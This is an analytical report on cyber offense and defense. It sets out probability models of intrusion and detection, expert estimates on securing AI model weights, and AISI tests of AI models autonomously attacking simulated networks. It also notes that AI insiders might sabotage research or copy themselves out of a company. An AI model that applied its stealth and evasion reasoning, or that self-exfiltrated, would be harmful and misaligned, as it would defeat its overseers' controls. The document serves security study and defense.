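Some teams start with access from the defenders or the test's organizers, so their results don't measure how hard it is to get in. An outsider's chance of reaching an objective is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of succeeding once inside. If a team that starts inside succeeds 80 percent of the time, an outsider with a 20 percent chance of getting in has a 16 percent chance overall. With the 95 percent chance of entry from the six-month example, the overall chance is 76 percent.

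Some red teams start a test with access that another team gained by attacking, rather than access granted by the organization being tested. The Pentagon's long-duration teams, for example, spend months getting inside and then hand their access to the teams that attack during an exercise, much as some criminal groups pass access to one another. A fair reading of a test depends on which kind of access the team had, but public summaries rarely give enough detail to tell.

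Red teams can also take chances that a real attacker would avoid, because a team that gets caught only has to write a report. This matters most for the fifth condition of an assume-breach defense, that intruders stand to lose something by trying, because the tests remove most of that risk.

Defenders who expect a test may also behave differently, but it is hard to predict how. They may watch their screens more closely than usual, or they may dismiss a real warning as part of the exercise. CISA avoided some of this by giving the federal agency's defenders no notice.

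Testing also tends to improve an organization's defenses. Testers explain each weakness, help to fix it and often return to check the repair. In FY2023, DOT&E wrote that commands almost always did better in later assessments. Commands that have been tested repeatedly are therefore probably better defended than military networks that have never been tested, so their results make the military as a whole look better defended than it is. The results are still good evidence that a determined organization can improve.

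### Recovery and lasting harm

Red teams have tested recovery far less than entry. In FY2019, DOT&E saw very few cases of defenders restoring their systems after an attack. Recovery often took longer than the exercise lasted, and most exercises did not let red teams do enough damage to make recovery necessary. Planners were reluctant to let an attack spoil training that involved thousands of people and had other goals.

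A command may know that a red team could have disabled a network, but not whether its staff could have kept working by other means. The Pentagon told commands in 2011 to practice under realistic attack, but in fiscal year 2022 its testing office, DOT&E, still had only limited data on whether they could sustain their missions against an advanced adversary. That year DOT&E urged the Pentagon to make fighting through a cyberattack an explicit goal of every major exercise.

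## Models of the contest between attacker and defender

Breach reports and red-team tests record how particular contests ended. Three simple models show which quantities decided them, and why people can disagree about whether the defenders of the same network could succeed. One model gives the probability that the attacker eventually gets in, another gives the probability that the attacker stays hidden, and a third compares the attacker's speed with the defenders'. The inputs below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

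### Getting in once and staying hidden throughout

Security specialists often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), contrasts this with defenders, who have to protect a vast number of possible entry points. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts applies here. With a chance p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

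1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is about 87 percent. A defender who relies on keeping attackers out therefore needs an extremely low p or a way to limit n.

Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that the saying reduces the defender's job to leaving no flaws to find. Many useful measures remove no flaws. Isolating a program from the rest of a computer, for example, forces an attacker to find another flaw before reaching anything valuable.

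Suppose an attacker must get through two layers of defense, and each attempt on a layer has a 2 percent chance of success. If defenders evict the attacker after every failure, each attempt must beat both layers, which has a 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, chance of happening. The attacker then has only about a 4 percent chance of getting through within 100 attempts. If the attacker can instead stay behind the first layer and keep trying the second, the chance of getting through both within 100 total attempts rises to about 60 percent. The second layer therefore adds far more protection when the defender also detects and evicts intruders.

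After entry, the arithmetic of repetition can work against the attacker. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes this point about people who try to misuse AI models. Someone who wants a dangerous answer needs to get past the model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection in every query. The same applies to an intruder moving through a network. If each step has a chance d of exposing the intruder, the chance of staying hidden through k steps is

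(1 − d)ᵏ

With d = 0.15 and k = 10, the intruder stays hidden about 20 percent of the time. If a more careful intruder lowers d to 0.02, the figure rises to 82 percent. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on a detection rate that a skilled attacker can reduce.

### What it costs to be caught

If an intruder has a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt and can start again after being caught, the chance that at least one of ten attempts goes undetected to the end is about 89 percent. Detection that only ends the current attempt therefore barely helps against an attacker with unlimited patience.

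The attacker's odds fall if each failure uses up something scarce. A team that has three usable zero-days and loses one each time it is caught has only about an even chance of succeeding before it runs out. Defenders may also learn from each failure. If they learn enough to halve the attacker's chance on each new try, the attacker succeeds within ten tries about 35 percent of the time instead of 89. Attackers learn from failures too, and a team that learns faster than its target could succeed more than 89 percent of the time.

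Some attackers will give up before they run out of tools. If success is worth V to the attacker and being caught means a loss of L, a single attempt with a 20 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if L is less than about a quarter of V. At an 82 percent chance, the attacker would accept a loss of up to about 4.5 times V, so stealthier attackers are harder to deter.

Spies have long worked under this constraint. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015) that covert attackers must hold back against complex targets because exposure can ruin the mission or bring retaliation. They add that defenders can use deception themselves to confuse or trap intruders. A decoy account raises d without requiring defenders to recognize suspicious behavior among thousands of normal logins.

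These calculations treat attempts and steps as independent, but in practice they rarely are. A weakness that affects every step helps the intruder stay hidden. Suppose half of all organizations can't monitor their network appliances, so that d is 0 for an intruder who stays there, while in the other half d is 0.30. The average d is still 0.15, but the chance of staying hidden through ten steps is about 51 percent instead of 20 percent. BRICKSTORM's operators exploited a blind spot of this kind.

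Dependence has the opposite effect on repeated attempts, because whatever stops the first attempt on a well-defended organization also stops the others. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of success against half of organizations and none against the rest, the average is again 2 percent, but 100 attempts on each organization breach only about 49 percent of them.

### The race against time

The stealth calculation also assumes that detection stops the intruder immediately. In practice, the intruder keeps working while the defenders respond. If the response takes as long as four of the intruder's ten steps, only detection in the first six steps comes in time. With d = 0.15, this raises the intruder's chance of success from 20 percent to about 38 percent. If the response takes longer than all ten steps, even detection at the first step comes too late.

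Whether defenders can meet the earlier time condition, D + C < O, depends heavily on the attacker's speed. A human team that takes 12 hours for each of ten steps reaches its objective in 120 hours. Defenders who detect the team after 72 hours and contain it in another 24 finish at hour 96, a day before it would reach its objective. If they took 14 days to detect it, the median dwell time Mandiant reported for 2025, they would be nine days too late.

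If an AI system completes the same ten steps in six minutes each, it finishes in one hour, and the same defenders arrive 95 hours too late. Faster detection alone may not help them. If software detects the intruder after five minutes but an analyst takes two hours to approve isolating the compromised machine, the defenders are still more than an hour too late. If the software can isolate the machine within a minute without approval, they stop the attack with at least 54 minutes to spare.

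| Case | Detection (D) | Containment (C) | Time to objective (O) | Defense holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacker, human defenders | 72 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours | Yes |
| AI attacker, human defenders | 72 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour | No |
| AI attacker, automatic detection, human approval | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour | No |
| AI attacker, automatic detection and isolation | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 hour | Yes |

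An attacker that works at machine speed does not necessarily win, but it leaves people no time to check the defensive software's decisions. Software that examines a million harmless events a day and misjudges one in 10,000 would cut off a machine or an account by mistake 100 times a day. An attacker could also provoke such mistakes on purpose, using the organization's own defenses to disrupt its work.

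Speed can make an intruder easier to notice. Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that AI makes attacks more efficient but not necessarily more effective. His example is the OpenAI model that took 17,600 actions within four days when it broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the stealth formula, an intruder taking that many actions has an even chance of staying hidden only if each action has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being detected. The actual requirement is less strict because thousands of near-identical actions either trigger an alarm together or not at all.

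Maschmeyer describes a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which an attacker who gains on one tends to lose on the others. This matters most for espionage, where an alarm may ruin the operation even if the attacker gets the files. It matters less for sabotage, because an attacker who needs one hour can risk being detected if nobody will respond for two hours.

### Anderson's bug hunters and what happens when both sides grow

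*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage, but that there is no consensus. Much of the disagreement comes from scholars analyzing different parts of an attack.

The classic argument that attackers have the advantage concerns the search for flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He can test for 1,000 hours a year, enough to find one bug. Brian, who has to stop him, has 10 million hours of testing a year.

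Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, or 1 percent of the total. (The paper prints 100,000 and 10 percent, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Although he puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy, the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is only 1 percent. He would need about 230 years to raise that to 90 percent. Anderson concludes that even a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex.

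Anderson considered three possible solutions. Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs only 100 helpers. A single change, such as a better compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run), might remove a whole class of bugs. Or the maker could keep the security-critical part of the software small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract. In markets where an early lead tends to last, vendors benefit from shipping a product quickly and fixing it later.

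Governments have poor incentives too. An American agency that reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft protects its own citizens but gives up the chance to use the flaw to spy on foreigners. Its staff get credit for successful operations abroad, while their superiors may never learn of the attacks that a report would have prevented.

Brian's position could still improve if both sides found bugs much faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens as attacker and defender both invest more. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D here stand for the number that the attacker and the defender each find, up to N. If they search independently, the expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with is

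A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker and defender put in equal effort. If each finds one flaw, the attacker has an expected 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different one. The expected number peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine and zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, by exploiting gaps in the defender's coverage, and later helps the defender, who closes those gaps.

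In Anderson's example, the formula gives Paddy about one zero-day at the start and 25 if both men become 50 times as productive. His total falls back to one when they are about 99 times as productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume here that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. But they can greatly delay the fall in Paddy's total. If testers increasingly rediscover old bugs, as Anderson's inputs imply, his total keeps rising until both men are 100 times as productive, and doesn't return to one until they are about 650 times as productive.

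Several other factors affect when the advantage shifts. Automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human testers do, which would favor the defender. New flaws favor the attacker, and the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers introduce them. The two sides' capabilities may also grow at different rates. CNAS warns that the rising cost of running the most capable AI could favor well-resourced attackers, who can concentrate on a few valuable targets.

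The model also covers only unknown flaws. In the model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it, but in practice the fix still has to reach every machine. Salt Typhoon got into telecom companies through flaws with published fixes, so better bug-hunting would not have stopped it. The model also excludes attacks that deceive people, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave for later work. An organization can't find and fix every way of persuading its employees, so its defenses against these attacks may never be complete.

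### Why complex attacks are hard for attackers too

Critics of "offense dominance" concentrate on the stages of an attack that come after finding a flaw. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Kello argued over whether the internet had given attackers a revolutionary advantage. Kello had stressed the enormous cost of defending against attacks. Lindsay replied that if attacking were so easy, there should have been many major attacks, yet only Stuxnet was known to have damaged physical infrastructure.

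Lindsay also argued that Stuxnet had been difficult for its makers. The Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, and the intelligence agencies already had expertise to draw on. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance. They then designed the worm to make enrichment less efficient rather than to cause a catastrophic breakdown, which Lindsay takes as a sign that they worried about getting caught. Iran had neglected simple precautions such as changing default passwords. After the worm was discovered, security researchers around the world gave Iran free analysis and fixes.

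The need for secrecy limited what Stuxnet could do. In the stealth model, a more destructive attack would have raised d. Secrecy limits only attackers who have a reason to stay hidden, so it would not limit a saboteur who needs to strike only once.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) assesses the balance between offense and defense for one operation between two particular adversaries, rather than for cyberspace as a whole. Slayton compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's. Skilled labor is the main cost on both sides, so the result depends heavily on how well each organization manages complicated technology. She attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly to defenders' poor management and attackers' relatively simple goals.

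Attacks become harder as their goals become more complex. Sabotaging a centrifuge requires knowledge of the physical process, which engineers often pass on in person without writing it down. Attackers may therefore need human spies, who are expensive and can be caught. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. But she warns against complacency, because both sides valued the program at far more than the operation cost, so a determined attacker may be willing to pay.

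Lindsay and Slayton both rely heavily on Stuxnet, and their argument is weaker for theft. Copying emails takes far less knowledge of the victim's work than sabotaging a centrifuge, and Storm-0558 and the OPM intruders both got what they wanted. Anderson's argument is strongest for gaining entry, while Lindsay's and Slayton's is strongest for objectives that require detailed knowledge of the target.

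Maschmeyer agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe that AI may help attackers first and defenders later, but for a different reason. He expects a dangerous period because many organizations adopt AI defenses slowly, followed by an advantage for defenders because AI is better at detecting patterns than at creativity and deception. If AI became as good at deception as at detection, his argument for a lasting defensive advantage would be much weaker, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument about defenders covering all the flaws would be unaffected.

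### What each side can change

| Quantity | What a more capable attacker changes | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry per attempt (p) | Finds new flaws and writes more convincing messages | Install fixes and require a second login step |
| Number of attempts (n) | Works faster and attacks through many routes at once | Make each failure expensive |
| Chance of detection per step (d) | Uses real accounts and imitates normal work | Collect more logs and plant decoys |
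| Number of steps (k) | Finds shorter routes | Limit privileges and divide the network |
| Time to the objective (O) | Works faster | Put more obstacles in the way |
| Detection and containment time (D + C) | Hides longer and disrupts the response | Automate and rehearse |
| Cost of being caught (L) | Uses disposable tools and hides its identity | Expose the attacker and share its methods |

The number of steps is the factor the defender controls most directly, because it designs the network. But extra steps help much less against a quiet intruder. Going from 10 steps to 20 cuts an intruder's chance of staying hidden from 20 percent to 4 percent when d is 0.15, but only from 82 percent to 67 percent when d is 0.02. The defender would need about 80 steps to bring the quiet intruder's chance down to 20 percent, and every obstacle on that path also slows down employees.

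An intruder who reaches the trusted core can change several of these quantities at once. Suppose the noisier intruder, with d = 0.15, takes control of the log servers on the fourth of ten steps and can hide everything afterward. Only the first four steps then carry a risk of detection, and the chance of staying hidden rises from 20 percent to 52 percent. The remaining six obstacles may still slow the intruder down, but the delay doesn't help defenders who don't know about the intrusion.

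## Expert estimates of what would stop the strongest human attackers

No public record shows how often a top intelligence service's best operations fail, so planners have to rely on expert estimates. In January 2013 the US Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. Attackers in tiers I and II exploit known flaws, and those in tiers III and IV can discover new ones. Those in tiers V and VI are states that can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws, for example by tampering with a product before the target buys it.

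The board concluded that nobody could confidently defend against the top tiers with the technology of the time. It therefore advised the Pentagon to protect some systems more strongly than others. It said the Pentagon should make sure the nuclear deterrent would survive a top-tier attack, then separate and harden a small set of conventional forces, such as some long-range bombers and submarines. For everything else, the Pentagon should aim to stop low- and middle-tier attackers.

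This advice works only if the essential part of an organization is small enough to separate from the rest. For AI companies, that part may be their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The research organization RAND (2024) studied what it would take to prevent their theft. A company can keep the weights on a few servers, and copying them is easier to notice because they can take up terabytes. They are also worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and can ignore its developer's restrictions.

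### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defense

RAND divides attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
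| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top state on one of its highest priorities |

The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Most organizations will therefore never face an OC5 attack, and few could justify paying for a defense against one.

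Each security level (SL) is meant to stop attackers in the operational capacity (OC) category with the same number. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to do so, at least in most cases. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations.

Starting at SL3, RAND requires defenders to assume breach and expect attackers with access or abilities they did not foresee. Because SL4 already requires the highest stage of zero trust in CISA's maturity model, SL5 relies on other measures, including complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone and strict limits on suppliers.

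SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker had a 70 percent chance of getting through each layer, they would get through two layers 49 percent of the time and eight layers about 6 percent of the time. But if one stolen administrator account opens all eight layers, they provide no more protection than a single layer.

### How the chance of success rises with the attacker

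RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, and 18 worked or had worked at leading AI organizations. The others came from the security industry or specialized in insider threats.

RAND listed 38 distinct methods, or attack vectors, that could help someone steal weights, ranging from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It looked for evidence that attackers had used each one. It also included a few that most commenting experts thought likely to emerge, or that several experts said attackers had used in cases that remain secret.

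The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The final scores are RAND's rounded judgment of where opinion centered, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (over 80 percent).

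The experts estimated that OC1 and OC2 attackers have at most a 20 percent chance of getting into an air-gapped network, OC3 and OC4 attackers a 20 to 40 percent chance, and OC5 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance. By these estimates, an ordinary state operation (OC4) is little more likely to get past an air gap than a criminal syndicate (OC3), while a top-priority operation (OC5) is much more likely to succeed. Stuxnet fits this pattern, since its makers spent years preparing and reportedly had help from a recruited engineer.

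Other vectors rise at different points:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using a large supply of zero-days | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting into an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

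OC3 attackers have an estimated chance of success of over 80 percent on 2 of the 38 attack vectors, OC4 attackers on 9, and OC5 attackers on 20.

For these figures, the experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 defenses, plus whatever specific defense the vector is meant to overcome, such as an air gap. An attack also counted as a success if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The figures therefore do not mean that an OC5 attacker has an 80 percent chance of stealing the weights of a well-defended model.

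A real theft combines several vectors. Suppose one route to the weights takes three steps, and the attacker has an independent 70 percent chance of succeeding at each. The route then works about 34 percent of the time. If the attacker can try five such routes independently, the chance that at least one works is about 88 percent. RAND therefore warns that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

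### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. To reach SL5, companies would need equipment that did not yet exist, and probably help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts in this field therefore believe the best human attackers can defeat any defense, but there is no consensus.

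*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out, in a preliminary draft, what SL5 would require in practice. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published it on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features.

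The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. It proposes five grades of vetting, the highest of which includes interviews and intensive monitoring, as the closest a company can come to a government security clearance. If that is not enough, companies may need classified contracts, intelligence from the government or new laws.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a design for facilities that only run finished models, and RAND claims that builders could construct them to SL5 today with proven technology. This conflicts less with RAND's 2024 judgment than it seems to, because the facilities would do much less than an AI company does. They would have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects,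 but it is still urging interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is an engineering judgment that has not been tested against an attacker.

### The main measures and what they cost

Isolation changes how a company works more than the other measures do. Thiergart and colleagues would put all development, training and internal use of the protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, they would keep the weights in smaller "enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Engineers could do ordinary research on the wider isolated network, but they couldn't run a new program in an enclave until it had been tested and signed.

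The enclaves also physically limit how fast data can leave, which should prevent theft even if other defenses fail. For example, if the weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabit per second, an intruder who controlled the whole connection would need about 185 days to copy them. The limit makes O longer in the time condition, D + C < O, whether or not defenders notice the intruder, but they still have to find the intruder within those six months.

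But this limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites, which normally requires exchanging huge amounts of data. Staff would have to make larger transfers by carrying encrypted disks between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make such training infeasible, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough to use instead.

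RAND's data center design also uses data diodes, hardware links that let data pass in only one direction. An intruder cannot send stolen files out through a diode that only carries data in. However, a facility that returns responses to queries has to send data out, so its designers must also control what the outgoing link can carry.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. RAND proposes it for the rules that govern data moving between parts of the facility and for other critical components. A proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes that testing might miss, but it doesn't protect against a bribed guard or a mistake in the specification.

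Proofs are practical only for small systems, which is one reason RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible. A facility with a single purpose and a security-minded buyer might avoid the commercial pressures that made Anderson doubt this approach. Its users would have to do without frequent updates and convenient connections to other systems.

Some of the necessary equipment also isn't available yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or physically tampers with the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to withstand physical attacks.

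Companies may find these costs easier to accept if less of their income comes from outside users. Thiergart and colleagues expect this at a company whose AI does most of its research, because its best models would be more valuable inside the company than as products. Until then, a company that isolates its best model gives up much of the income it could earn from that model.

### Secrets that fit into a conversation

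Isolation works much less well for the research ideas behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to these ideas, drawing on 20 experts and a list of 44 attack vectors. Six of the vectors are specific to ideas, including drawing information out of someone in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

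With a limit of one megabit per second, stealing two terabytes of weights would take half a year, but a two-page description of a new training method would get through in a fraction of a second. An employee could also memorize the description. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on dividing knowledge into compartments, so that no one person knows all of the company's methods.

Protecting ideas at the top two levels would affect employees' private lives. At level 4, employees would have to report personal relationships, take mandatory vacations so that colleagues can spot irregularities, and follow strict rules on foreign travel. Level 5 would also ban remote work and possibly provide living quarters on site. Researchers in the most sensitive compartments could not work in any other, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas.

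The experts in this study disagreed about physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered such measures essential against state attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence experts know of attacks that have never become public or are used to workplaces where nobody questions the cost.

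### Where AI companies stand in late 2026

The RAND studies and the SL5 draft don't grade individual companies, so readers have to infer where companies fall on the scale from general remarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers may already be implementing the measures for the lower levels and could probably begin on level 3 now. Neither statement is based on an audit.

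In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put into effect a security standard meant to protect against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state operations that specifically target the company or the most sophisticated insiders. It is close to SL3, but with less protection against insiders than SL3 requires.

Senior security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, though they may not endorse all of it. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that the people closest to the work do not think any company is at SL5 today.

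Outside assessments are scarce. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team said the industry was "not yet there". The talk predates the 2026 documents and gives one person's opinion, so it is weak evidence about companies' current security.

The best guess from this thin evidence is that leading companies are around SL2 or SL3. RAND would not expect a company at those levels to reliably stop even a standard state operation, and a leading state can run more than 100 of these a year. Such states may not have stolen the weights, since they may have other priorities, but an undetected theft would leave no public record.

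### How far to trust the estimates

RAND's percentages, such as the 60 to 80 percent chance that an OC5 attacker could cross an air gap, are judgments rather than success rates measured from actual attempts. RAND also describes the scores inconsistently, in a note as the chance that an arbitrary attacker from the class succeeds, and in the accompanying explanation as the chance that the most capable one does. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both a criminal syndicate and an angry employee with no hacking skills.

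The estimates could be biased in either direction. RAND disregarded scores that known facts contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not use a method when several had already done so. Because failed attacks rarely become public, public cases can prove a low score wrong but hardly ever a high one, which may have pushed the scores up. But RAND suspects that it has underestimated the threat. Its national security experts said that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never been revealed, and there may be methods that none of the experts knew about. A state that has already paid for its tools can also reuse them at little extra cost.

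The 2026 study used a cruder method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts for yes-or-no ratings of feasibility, then combined them and converted the result to a five-point scale. The resulting score measures agreement more than the chance of success. If 18 of 20 experts think an attack is feasible, it gets a high score, even if each of them believes it would work only a third of the time.

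The biggest gap is that the scores assume a target with SL1 defenses, so they provide little evidence about how an OC5 attacker would fare against a facility with all the SL5 measures. RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it should stop and then lists measures that experts think would be enough. If the experts are wrong, a company could implement the whole list and still have its weights stolen.

No SL5 facility has a public record of resisting an OC5 attack, and such a record would be slow to build. Even if ten facilities each withstood one independent OC5 attack, the chance of success per attack could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Someone would also have to know that all ten attacks had taken place. Red teams cannot supply the missing evidence, since the Pentagon's teams could not routinely imitate the most advanced states.

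The scale also goes no higher than human organizations. An OC5 operation has the equivalent of 1,000 experts. The people RAND interviewed had experience with attackers of roughly that kind, but not with a superhuman adversary, which RAND has considered in a separate paper. For Thiergart and colleagues, insider threats do include AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. They expect many of the defenses against states to help, but leave measures specific to AI for a later version.

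RAND presents the levels as a rough aid to judgment, not a standard that a company can pass. It argues that they are needed mainly because AI companies had promised to match their security to the risks of their models without defining what that security would include. Without a common scale, two companies could both promise protection against states and mean very different things, and a government could not easily tell the difference. The scale also helps a company identify measures it has missed and measures it must start years in advance. For example, a company that waits for proof that SL5 works before planning an isolated building may not have the building in time.

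## Measurements of AI systems as attackers and defenders

Researchers can have an AI system attempt the same attack ten times on identical copies of a network, log every action and count the failures, which they can't do with an intelligence agency. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines the most capable AI models, often before their release.

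### Networks without defenders

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attackers). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

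AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at this range than the earlier one, because a gap at least this large in its favor would appear about 18 percent of the time if the two were equally good. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes systems that control physical equipment, but the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network.

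Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If a model has the same independent chance of getting through each of 32 steps, raising that chance from 96.3 to 98.4 percent doubles the share of attempts it completes, from 30 to 60 percent.

Both ranges were easy targets. They had no active defenders, and AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and didn't penalize them for actions that would trigger alarms. The results therefore measure whether a model can reach an objective from inside a weakly defended network, not whether it can break in or avoid detection.

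AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI needs harder tasks to find the limit of the model's abilities. Each task tests a narrow skill, and AISI timed human experts on only just over a third of them. These figures are good evidence that models are improving rapidly, but weak evidence of how they would perform against defended organizations.

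### A hardened network that nobody was watching

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The US security company SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, helped review the design. The simulated company separates its office, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic and runs software that automatically blocks some attacks. AISI did not plant a route through these defenses. Its only instruction to the models was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

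AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

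Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models also formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. An organization that has fixed every publicly known flaw might therefore still be vulnerable to these models.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OC1, RAND's class for amateur attackers, has a budget of up to $1,000, enough for five runs at $168 each. OC3, the class that includes criminal syndicates, could afford almost 6,000 runs. RAND set its budgets on the assumption that skill is expensive, and these prices weaken that assumption for at least one part of an attack.

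An amateur could not buy those five runs, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. But users can often remove the safeguards from openly available models that they run on their own computers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects openly available models with similar abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models are four to six months behind the leading ones.

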